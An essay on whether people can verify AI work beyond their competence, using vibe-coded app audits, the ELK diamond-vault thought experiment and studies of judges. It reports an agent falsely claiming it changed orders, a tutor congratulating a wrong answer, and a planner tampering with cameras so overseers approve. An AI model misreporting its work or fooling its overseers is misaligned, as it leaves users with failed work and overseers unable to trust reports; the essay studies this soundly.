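# When people can no longer check the work AI does for them

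## Why immediate wishes look easier to check than long-run values

People want things on very different scales, from an appointment on Tuesday to a good future for their grandchildren, so anyone who builds an AI system has to decide which wants it should serve. A familiar argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want, favours small and immediate wants because people can see for themselves whether they got them. But people now ask AI for code, proofs, analyses and plans that they could not have produced themselves and often cannot judge.

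Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI coding tool for an online booking and payment system and has one by the afternoon. When she books a slot from her phone, it appears in the shop's calendar, and when she pays a deposit with her own card, the money reaches her account. But she cannot tell whether the system stores her customers' card data safely, or whether a stranger could read the whole customer list by editing a web address. She has never written a program and would not know where to look in the code.

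Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found cases close to hers in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, an audit of 200 live web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely by themselves. In one application, the login code looked up the visitor's email address but let the visitor in without checking the password. A comment in the code left the check for later, and no one added it. An owner who logged in with her own correct password would have noticed nothing wrong.

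### Narrow and ambitious targets

The shop owner is the AI's principal, the person or organisation an AI system works for and whose wishes it ought to serve. Her immediate wish is what she wants from this task, a system that takes bookings and payments. She presumably also wants the system to keep card numbers away from thieves, though she did not say so.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's short essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015) describes two ends of a spectrum of things a person might mean by an AI that "learns what I want". At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If she died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months and years, it might follow subgoals radically different from any she would have picked, because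 it expects them to be more likely to lead to what she really wants. At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals she is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new problems.

Christiano's distinction is about what a system learns, but it also applies to what its developers aim for. A narrow target is AI that serves its principals' immediate wishes and near-term goals. An ambitious target is AI that serves what people value in the long run, including where they are unsure what that is.

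Christiano wrote that a narrow system does not replace a person's short-term goals with wildly different ones for the sake of her long-term values, though it may help her correct errors "that I would be able to recognize as such". If the booking system puts two customers in the same chair at three o'clock, the shop owner will recognise the error immediately. It is less clear whether she could recognise a table of unencrypted card numbers as an error. She might do so after a patient explanation or a course in web security, or she might simply take the AI's word for it. Christiano's phrase doesn't specify which of these counts as being able to recognise an error, and the same question applies to his later account of short-term preferences.

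Christiano thought the ambitious approach was much harder. It requires understanding human preferences in areas where people are very uncertain and answer even simple questions inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. It also requires extrapolating to unfamiliar matters, such as population ethics (how to weigh outcomes that differ in who exists and how many) and technologies nobody has foreseen. In many of these cases, he doubted that there is any unified notion of "what I want." He thought it was unclear how anyone would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

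### The argument from checking

Christiano argued for the narrow approach mainly on the grounds that it was tractable and close to existing problems. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) makes the argument about checking more clearly. Shah, also an alignment researcher, defined the narrow approach slightly differently, as producing the behaviour people want within some limited domain, but thought he and Christiano were describing the same idea. He observed that ambitious value learning tries to infer the criteria by which people judge situations to be good, and that people have not developed any criteria for situations no one has yet met.

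The supervisor's position looks better within a narrow domain. A system that only imitates her can do no better than she does, but one that learns from her judgements can surpass her because, as Shah put it, she can often evaluate whether some behaviour meets her preferences even if she can't perform it herself.

Such judgements reach an AI system both during training and in use. During training, people rate or compare its outputs, and developers fit a second model (a reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the system so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The system can therefore be rewarded for outputs that the raters wrongly favoured. In use, the principal accepts the result, sends it back or throws it away.

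How much the shop owner can accept or reject depends on how independently the system works. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, rank uses of AI coding tools on six levels by what the human still approves. On the lowest level, a programmer approves every suggested line before it enters the file. On the third, she approves each set of changes across several files. On the fifth, she approves only the finished outcome, such as a deployed application, and on the sixth, only the policies that govern the agent, plus exceptions. The shop owner is on the fifth level. She accepts or rejects the finished product after looking at the parts she can see.

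People also differ in how carefully they check. One respondent in the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they read through the results and ask someone or search "if something seems off". Another complained that having to check seems to defeat the purpose of AI. Others compare the answer with reputable websites, which is sensible for a factual question but doesn't help much with a unique payment system.

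With approval in both roles, the argument for narrow targets runs as follows.

1. A signal of success is only as good as the judge's ability to tell success from failure.
2. People can tell whether an AI system met their immediate wishes. They cannot tell whether it served their long-run values.
3. So a narrow target gives a better signal than an ambitious one, both to the developers who train the system and to the principals who decide whether to keep its work.

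Premise 1 is close to a truism, because a rater who approves good and bad answers alike gives the developers no useful training signal. Premise 2 makes two claims. The one about long-run values draws on the difficulties that Christiano and Shah described, and delay is another difficulty. If the shop owner asked for help living a life she would endorse at eighty, her verdict would arrive too late to correct much.

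### The objection

The objection goes after the other claim in premise 2, that people can tell whether an AI system met their immediate wishes.

4. People can tell whether an AI system met an immediate wish only where they are competent to judge the work.
5. A growing share of the work that people ask of AI lies outside their competence.
6. So for a growing share of requests premise 2 fails, and the argument gives no reason to expect a better signal from a narrow target.

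In *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) calls the boundary that premise 4 describes a person's "discernment horizon". Beyond it, they cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one because checking would take more skill than they have. Pesce argues that as machines become more capable, a given output will be beyond more people's horizons, and eventually some outputs will be beyond everyone's, though he holds that mechanical proof checkers will still work there. The horizon depends on the person as well as the task. A security engineer could probably settle in a morning what the shop owner cannot settle at all, but she would be just as unable to check a will that an AI drafted for her under foreign law.

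Christiano anticipated part of this problem in 2015. He wrote that a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and that people will want it to go well beyond fixing errors they can easily recognise and perform tasks in ways they would never have thought of. He therefore found it unclear whether anything short of the maximally ambitious approach would ultimately be enough.

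He still expected the narrow approach to go further than it first appears, for three reasons. An AI might learn robust versions of goals that people clearly have, such as staying in effective control of the systems they deploy, and pursue those goals as capably as it can. It might learn enough about a person's preferences to guide a long process of deliberation and remove some of the mistakes people make along the way. And people with AI assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so they would only need help with short-term goals.

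### How far the work outruns the people who ask for it

Software built from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding, offers the best evidence on premise 5, because so many people who cannot program now use it. Lovable, whose AI tool builds whole applications this way, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. The applications they audited came from a collection of 9,041 built with AI. The median one in that collection had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, which few shop owners could read, and was written in a little over eight days.

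Lovable has courted such customers. In May 2025, Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* covered an online thread in which the company promised to help users keep their apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". The company suggested a human security review for sensitive data.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues gave six leading coding agents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each request described what the software should do without mentioning security, much as the shop owner's would. One hidden set of tests checked whether the program's functions worked, and another attacked the program while it ran. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% of all programs both worked and withstood the attacks. For every agent, about two thirds or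 more of the working programs failed the security tests, and a user who tried only the functions would have approved them.

Wu and colleagues chose their scenarios partly for difficulty, and each one includes a point where earlier programmers had made mistakes, so the failure rate on an average request is probably lower. The gap between function and security also appears on SusVibes, another benchmark that tests the two separately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the frontier models of October 2026 had task pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

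Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications already on the public internet, which makes their audit a better guide to everyday use, although it covered only open-source projects. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications. More than half of all the vulnerabilities (55.5%) came from breaking what they call hidden security rules. These are requirements that the request did not spell out, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, and the visible functions often still work when they are not met.

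Sometimes the flaw is only a privacy setting. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with AI building tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed the setting.

Premise 5, that the share of such work is growing, is harder to document. According to an article from MIT Sloan, AI use has so far clustered in tasks where people can check the output quickly, but checking will likely become harder and slower as systems take on longer and riskier tasks. The article includes writing code among the quickly checked uses, which is reasonable if checking means seeing whether the program runs.

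Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those months, the estimated market value of the average task rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. These figures support premise 5 only indirectly, because neither measures whether users could have judged the work.

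Another finding in the same analysis seems to favour narrow targets. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, yet lacking a programming background made little difference to their success. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations met the strictest standard of success 29% of the time, against 34% for software professionals. Counting partial success, the figures were 88% and 89%. But Anthropic had only the transcripts, which a model read to judge whether each user had got what they set out to get. The strict standard also required evidence such as passing tests, saved changes to the code, or the user's confirmation. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the software afterwards. Managers had a slightly higher success rate than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may partly be because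 managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

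## The difference between being satisfied and getting what one asked for

The user confirmations that Anthropic counted as evidence of success directly show only that the user was pleased. The shop owner could honestly confirm that her booking system does what she asked while a stranger reads her customer list.

Fulfilment means that the result is what the principal wished for, even if she never finds out. Felt satisfaction is her approval of the result, which she may give even when it is not what she wished for. The argument from checking depends on the two occurring together, because developers and principals care about fulfilment but mostly have only approval as evidence of it.

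A person can be satisfied without getting what they asked for, or get it and be dissatisfied. If the shop owner's bank takes two days to show a card payment, she may decide that a good payment system is broken and send it back.

### The apple and the punch

Bertrand Russell's theory of desire in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) does not allow this distinction, because it defines what a person wants as whatever ends her striving. The definition, quoted in Griffin's *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (2015), relies on the idea of a "behaviour-cycle", a series of movements that tends to cause some result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle, normally in a period of calm, is its purpose, and an animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts. A hungry dog is restless until it finds food, so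 on this theory it wants food.

According to Griffin, Russell had two reasons for this view. He wanted to explain human desire in terms fairly similar to those people use for animals. Psychoanalysis had also persuaded him that people are often wrong about their own motives, so it seemed safer to watch what they do.

If Russell was right, it would be almost true by definition that people can tell whether an AI system met their immediate wishes. The shop owner asked for a payment system, tried it and stopped asking. On his view, she wanted whatever made her stop, including the unprotected card numbers.

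Ludwig Wittgenstein replied that, on this theory, if I want an apple and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite, the punch is what I wanted all along.

Russell should have anticipated this objection, because he had used a very similar argument against William James's theory of knowledge in 1913. He imagined looking for his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar that the dog had also fallen into. He finds the dog, but nobody would say he had known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's later definition of desire he must have wanted to fall into a cellar.

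Griffin considers a defence based on the word "tends", which is that searches for apples do not tend to end in punches. But this defence is circular, because we can't observe how searches for apples usually end without already knowing which behaviour is a search for an apple, and that is what the theory set out to explain. The shop owner's case raises a further difficulty. Searches for apples rarely end in a punch, but requests for payment software normally end when the software appears to work. If what people want is whatever usually ends their search, then these customers want the appearance of working software.

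The terms fulfilment and satisfaction come from this debate. Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020) defines fulfilling a desire as making its content true. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, getting one fulfils her desire, but it may not satisfy her, because she may still be hungry or regret having eaten it. A cheese sandwich might satisfy her more than any ham sandwich would have, even though her desire for ham would go unfulfilled. Baumann also distinguishes both from a desire merely ceasing, as may happen when someone gives up on having spaghetti carbonara tonight.

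The punch ends the wish, and Baumann thinks Russell could have dealt with this case by requiring that the ending be pleasant and result from the person's own behaviour. But he thinks Russell's account has a deeper fault that can't be fixed. An apple fulfils the wish for an apple because an apple is what the person wished for. Whether eating it will also please them is a separate question, which only experience can answer.

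A wish usually includes more than the words that express it. In another of Baumann's examples, Mary wants her friends to stop quarrelling, but she does not want to shoot them to end the quarrel. The shop owner also has an unspoken wish about card numbers.

Baumann keeps something of Russell's view. A rational person who believes that she wants an apple also believes that an apple would satisfy her, at least to some degree, which is why it sounds odd to say "I want an apple, but it won't satisfy me in any way." This may help explain why people confuse fulfilment with satisfaction. They expect to be satisfied when they get what they want, so when they feel satisfied they conclude that they got it, even though something else may have caused the feeling.

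Philosophers still disagree about how a wish comes to be about something. Crane argues in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation* that Wittgenstein's remarks do not solve that problem. Whatever the answer, fulfilment differs from satisfaction, because a person who wished for an apple can be pleased without getting it.

### The diamond in the vault

The man in Wittgenstein's example knows that he has no apple, and Annie can see that her sandwich is cheese, so neither is mistaken about whether their wish came true. In another thought experiment, the owner of a vault does make this mistake.

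In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) write that some futures "look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad". In their example, an AI model predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. A planning program searches for actions after which, according to the model, the owner will like what she sees on the screen. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others tamper with the cameras so that the screen still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner sees the same picture in both cases and approves of both.

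The thief can fool the owner even when every camera works and they all agree. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, describes a variant in which the thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. More cameras would make the theft harder, but the owner would still be judging from video whether the real diamond is there.

The cheese sandwich gives some support to the view that an assistant should aim for people's satisfaction and not worry about fulfilment, because Annie knows what she is eating and likes it. The vault owner, however, is satisfied only because she doesn't know what happened. Under Christiano and colleagues' definition, the model "knows" facts, such as the tampering, that would change people's evaluation if they learned them. The owner's satisfaction will probably end when she tries to sell the diamond.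 The shop owner would likewise withdraw her approval as soon as she understood how the system stores her customers' card numbers.

Christiano and colleagues want to train the model to report such facts. One idea from ARC is to find the normal explanation for why a diamond appears on camera, and then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. The normal explanation is roughly that light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When ARC proposed this, it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

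The two owners make the same mistake for different reasons. The vault owner would recognize a theft and object to it, but she doesn't see the evidence. The shop owner can open every file of her program, but she lacks the expertise to read them.

### How much to infer from approval

The thought experiments show that being satisfied and getting what one asked for do not always go together. How much an observer can infer from a principal's approval depends on how often one occurs without the other.

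Felt satisfaction tracks fulfilment when the principal is more likely to approve work that met her wish than work that did not. Let *s* be the share of all work that meets the wish, *t* the share of this good work that she approves, and *f* her false acceptance rate, the share of failed work that she approves. Her satisfaction tracks fulfilment if *t* is greater than *f*. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a piece of work met her wish, given that she approved it:

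P(met | approved) = *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all work that is both good and approved. The denominator is the share she approves, whether good or failed. The table applies the formula to three principals, each with 1,000 pieces of work.

| *s* | *t* | *f* | Good work approved | Failed work approved | Share of approved work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
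| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 540 | 120 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 540 | 360 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 855 | 45 | 0.95 |

The principal in the top row can tell good work from bad reasonably well, and her approval raises the probability of success from the base rate of 0.60 to 0.82. In the middle row, she approves failed work as readily as good work, so her approval leaves the probability at 0.60.

The principal in the bottom row is no better at judging, yet 95% of the work she approves is good because 95% of all the work is good. She is like the person in Russell's example who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Losing the ability to check work therefore doesn't necessarily mean getting bad work. A shop owner who knows nothing about security could be well served for years by an AI system that nearly always writes secure code.

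But she would have no way of noticing if the share of good work changed. If an update to the system cut it from 95% to 60%, she would still approve 90% of the work, because she cannot tell good work from bad. A principal with the judgement shown in the top row would see her approval rate fall from 87% to 66%, and she might well complain.

The same formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that approved work is good equal the odds for all work, *s*/(1 − *s*), multiplied by *t*/*f*. In the top row, that is 1.5 times 3, or 4.5 to 1. Only the ratio of *t* to *f* matters, so strictness by itself doesn't make approval more reliable. A principal who approves 30% of good work and 10% of failed work also has a ratio of 3, so her approval is just as reliable, though she sends back 70% of the good work.

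When much of the work is bad, a judge has to be very accurate for nearly all of the work she approves to be good. If 60% of the work is good and she approves 90% of that good work, she can approve only about 7% of the bad work for 95% of her approvals to be correct.

Approval can also be informative even when most of the approved work is bad. In the security tests by Wu and colleagues, a user who approved every working program would have rejected some bad programs and no good ones, but most of the programs she approved would still have been insecure.

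A single value of *f* hides large differences between kinds of failure, since the shop owner will almost always notice a double booking and almost never notice an unprotected card number. If developers fix only the failures that customers complain about, most of the remaining failures will be ones that customers miss. Her false acceptance rate will then rise even though her judgment is no worse.

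### Satisfying conversations and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper by three Amazon researchers, measures how well satisfaction tracks success in customer service. It audits a common way of choosing between AI agents, in which developers have each agent talk to simulated customers, ask a language model to score the conversations, and release the agent with the higher score. This method only makes sense if the scores are related to whether the agent completed the customers' tasks.

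As part of the audit, three people read 150 conversations between an AI agent and a simulated customer, 85 about retail orders and 65 about flights. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 without knowing which version of the agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. A largely automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with what the task required. By that measure, the agent succeeded in 64 conversations and failed in 86.

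The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfying, meaning 5 or higher, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, almost the same as the failure rate for all 150 (57.3%). The raters approved 17 of the 64 successes and 23 of the 86 failures, so *t* and *f* were both about 27%. They were strict, and about equally strict with successes and failures. Bodhwani and colleagues call the 57.5% a false-accept rate, but it is the share of approved conversations that had failed. The false acceptance rate defined above is the share of failures that were approved, which is about 27%.

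With only 40 satisfying conversations, the sampling error is about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the near-perfect match with the base rate is partly luck. But across all 150 of the panel's conversations, satisfaction was also a poor guide to success, with a slightly negative correlation (−0.147). Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better guides.

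In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent didn't change one of the orders but reported that it had made the changes. The customer left satisfied, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately impaired four of the twelve versions of an agent they tested. They cut one off after a few steps, and it completed none of its tasks, yet the panel gave it an average score of 4.64, the second highest of the twelve. The panel did score the other three impaired versions below all eight that worked normally.

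A language model that read the customer's task and the agent's actions in the database, as well as the conversation, did better. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% had failed, but only 20.0% of the conversations this judge approved had failed. It approved about 53% of the successes and 20% of the failures. When a judge saw only the visible conversation, 32.7% of the conversations it approved had failed.

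Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on access to evidence, not on the model's capability. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate evidence, because the instructions differed too. They told the better-informed judge to consider whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task, and the other to go by how the conversation felt. The better-informed judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, and its advantage was smaller in the comparison alongside the human panel, where 30 of the 63 conversations it approved had failed.

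The human raters were similarly told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". They were third parties reading simulated conversations, with no orders of their own at stake. The result is good evidence that a pleasant conversation doesn't show that the task was completed. It is much weaker evidence about real customers, who would discover the mistake when the wrong T-shirt arrived.

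*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) scores satisfaction with the agent separately from satisfaction with the outcome. A warm agent who leaves the problem unsolved scores high on the first and low on the second. The argument from checking is about approval of the outcome, which the panel did not rate separately.

Some evidence suggests that users' satisfaction better reflects whether a task succeeded once they have checked the outcome themselves. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents carry out tasks on websites for simulated users, who rate their satisfaction when the agent reports back and again after checking the site. The probability that a successful task got a higher rating than a failed one was 0.62 at delivery and 0.76 after the check, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

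Checking also misled some of the simulated users. They had asked only for a draft, or to review the work before the agent went ahead, and the agent had correctly stopped as requested. At delivery, 62% of them judged the task done. When they checked the site and found nothing changed, their average satisfaction fell to 1.86 out of 5.

In most of these cases the judges, like the vault owner, lacked evidence. They didn't need special expertise to tell whether a T-shirt was purple. But Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at mathematics tutoring, where people could often see the evidence. People rated 31 tutoring conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those had reached a wrong answer. That figure alone doesn't show whether the ratings were informative, because that depends on the share of all the conversations that reached a wrong answer.

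In one problem, eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The AI tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but then gave a total of 165 and congratulated the student. The human rater scored the tutor 10 out of 10. The correct total is 330, which the rater could have found by multiplying 30 by 11.

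## What a person must be able to tell apart in order to judge work

The person who gave the ball-passing tutor full marks could have caught the mistake in a few seconds, but the shop owner could spend a whole weekend on her booking system without finding out how it stores card numbers.

Checking competence is the ability to tell whether work does what a person wanted. The rater and the shop owner both approved something wrong, but a reminder to check would help only the rater, who had this competence and didn't use it. The shop owner can't tell whether the work is secure.

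A person can tell good work from bad without being able to do the work, whether or not checking is generally easier than doing. A diner who cannot cook can still tell when fish is burnt, but she may not be able to taste bacteria that will make her ill.

Access to evidence is a separate requirement, and the vault owner lacks only that. A security engineer who had only screenshots of the booking page could judge the work no better than the shop owner could until someone gave her the code.

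Time and attention are also separate from knowledge of the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge AI answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The scientists found many mistakes unaided, but a list of 20 common error patterns seemed to help them see others they had overlooked, especially faulty citations and subtle fabrications. They already knew their own papers, so the list presumably helped by directing their attention.

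Knowing the subject helped in a way that a list could not. In an earlier phase, an expert saw that an AI answer about testing a microphone array had left out the main early test and so confused the order of events. The team's language-model specialist noted that crucial information was missing but missed the mistake in the order.

It can be hard to say which of these a person lacks. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals a plain-language account of an AI's data analyses. They warned them that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its methods in their own words, and offered the best three a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. The participants still missed serious flaws, many of which they could have seen without technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price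 between $800 and $1,200. Five of the ten participants noticed that it had tried only $1,000.

Virk and Liu then showed other participants with similar backgrounds new AI answers laid out in clearly separated steps. Eight of nine noticed the same flaw, though nobody had taught them anything about pricing. The samples are small, so the improvement could be partly luck, but it suggests that some people who miss a flaw in a paragraph of text can see it when the steps are separated.

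### Competence in one thing and not another

Nobody is competent to check a piece of work in every respect. The shop owner can judge very well whether her system takes bookings, and probably better than any engineer whether it leaves enough time between customers, but she cannot judge whether it is secure. According to premise 4 of the objection, people can tell whether a wish was met only where they are competent to judge the work. This premise therefore has to apply to every property the wish includes. Her wish includes safe card numbers, so being able to judge the bookings is not enough.

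Professionals have gaps of the same kind. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in authorisation, the rules about who may do what, that more senior developers missed. The paper attributes this to specific security knowledge and deliberate checking habits. This is a single case, and *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found no significant effect of security experience on the security scores of developers' code. But those scores reflect how well people wrote code and prompted the AI as well as how well they checked the results.

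One participant in that experiment trusted the code from Google's Gemini because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to know if it was insecure. Without that knowledge, they had nothing to compare the code against.

### Four programs in two groups

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) defines a judge by what it cannot tell apart. Let *P*(*s*) be what the judge perceives when shown a case *s*. Two cases *s* and *s′* belong to the same group if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*). Every case falls into exactly one group, and the groups together form the judge's partition.

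Suppose that the judge's verdict depends on the case only through what the judge perceives. Then there is some rule *g* for which

verdict(*s*) = *g*(*P*(*s*)).

If *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*), then *g*(*P*(*s*)) = *g*(*P*(*s′*)) for any rule *g*, however sophisticated or strict, so the two cases get the same verdict. This is both the statement and the full proof of Mahran's Lemma 4.

A test is gradable by a judge if any two cases that the judge cannot tell apart have the same acceptable answers. Mahran is writing about tests that an evaluator sets for an AI system, but the idea also applies to a customer judging a finished program. The program is then the case, and the possible answers are "accept" and "reject".

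Suppose the shop owner judges four booking programs by using them. A colleague who is a security engineer has the code for all four but can't run it.

| Program | Runs | Secure | Right verdict | Shop owner's group | Engineer's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | accept | works | safe |
| B | yes | no | reject | works | unsafe |
| C | no | yes | reject | broken | safe |
| D | no | no | reject | broken | unsafe |

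The shop owner can grade the question "Does it run?" because the right answer is yes for both programs in one of her groups and no for both in the other. But she cannot grade "Does it run and keep card numbers safe?", because she would have to accept program A and reject program B, and they are in the same group. She can only accept or reject each group as a whole, which gives her four possible rules, and none of them accepts only A.

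Further test bookings won't help her, because A and B respond to every booking in the same way. Being stricter won't help either. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each working program, she would accept half of the secure ones and half of the insecure ones. Mahran counts such a coin toss as part of the case, so the lemma still holds. Her verdicts still wouldn't depend on whether a program is secure, so her approval still wouldn't be evidence that card numbers are safe.

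If she opened the files, she would see that the code of A differs from the code of B. She could then tell the two programs apart, and each would get its own group, but she still wouldn't know which one to accept. A forager has the same problem when she can see that one mushroom has white gills and another has brown ones but doesn't know which is poisonous.

Mahran allows that telling cases apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A system that can copy its input exactly must separate that input from every other, even if it understands none of them. To check work, a person must sort cases into fine enough groups and know the right verdict for each.

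### Learning, instruments and second opinions

People can extend their limits by learning, using tools and asking other people. The model allows for this, because each of these can help a person tell more cases apart, but each also has conditions that the shop owner may not meet.

Experiments show that people can learn to tell AI-written texts from human ones. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who got feedback after their answers were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who got none. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, which is unlikely to happen by guessing, so they could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but had the labels reversed. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern. Long exposure may also be enough. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that non-experts did little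 better than chance, while five expert annotators were highly accurate without training.

Those participants were judging who wrote a text, not whether it was good, but the experiments still show that learning depends on feedback. The shop owner will learn of double bookings as soon as two customers arrive at three o'clock. She will get no feedback about card storage until someone steals the card numbers, and perhaps not even then, since her customers may never work out which shop the thief got them from.

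A tool can help someone who has learned nothing. Mahran doesn't specify what counts as part of the judge, so one can treat the shop owner and a security scanner as a single judge with a finer partition than hers. If the scanner shows green for program A and red for B, she can act on the colour, provided the scanner is right. But she has to be able to interpret the difference in its output, and a log of four hundred technical warnings might not help her. Virk and Liu had a similar problem when they added two alternatives to each step of the AI's analysis. In many cases the alternatives had little effect, even where they pointed directly to a shortcoming, and two participants found them too technical. Four of the nine people who saw the alternatives noticed the pricing flaw, compared with eight of nine who saw the steps alone.

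When judges pool what they can tell apart, two cases remain indistinguishable only if every judge confuses them. Mahran calls the resulting partition the join. The engineer in the table cannot tell A from C or B from D, so she cannot judge whether a program meets the shop owner's wish either. She and the shop owner can judge this together, because only program A is in both the "works" group and the "safe" group. A second shop owner who also judged by making bookings would add nothing, because both owners would confuse the same programs.

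Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, shows how much a varied group can add, though with AI reviewers rather than people. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when reviewers pool their complaints.

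The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Virk and Liu's participants also had trouble seeing what was missing. They were better at flagging faulty logic, and none named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales data. The missing password check on the login page in Deng and colleagues' audit was also an omission.

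### Unreliable judges

Most real judges catch some errors of a given kind and miss others, whereas the partition model describes a judge who either can or cannot tell two cases apart. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

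Someone who couldn't detect these errors would have objected to correct and wrong ratings equally often. The experts accepted 90% of the correct ratings and 56% of the wrong ones, so their approval was weak evidence that a rating was correct.

This difference affects whether adding reviewers helps. If two such experts made their mistakes independently, both would miss only about 31% of the errors (0.56 × 0.56), though at least one of them would object to 19% of the correct ratings. In practice the gain would be smaller, because experts tend to miss the same difficult cases. Adding shop owners would not help, because each of them would let through every insecure program that worked.

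Even specialists can miss many errors in their own field. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists reviewed 300 reports containing 335 known errors. They identified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, while an AI model identified 96%.

### Does experience help people find errors?

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether experienced people catch more errors. They studied 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has the properties it should. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

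The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the incorrect ones. If half of all assertions are correct, about 59% of those that such a judge accepts will be correct, only slightly better than the 50% from accepting everything. The programmers were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

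The hardest example was a function that returns the numbers found in both of two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion is true only if it returns two. The mistake would not show up on lists without repeated numbers. Only 10% of the participants who saw the incorrect assertion recognised the mistake, though 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

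Inattention was probably part of the problem. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who did better, and explanations didn't help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did. So the shop owner may not be able to judge her system's security even after the AI has explained it to her.

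The results were different for radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool that marks suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The tool had marked at least one harmless spot in half of the scans. The table shows how often the radiologists rated such a spot as certainly not an aneurysm, and what share of the real aneurysms they found.

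| Readers | Harmless spots dismissed, without AI | With AI | Real aneurysms found, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 94% | 97% |

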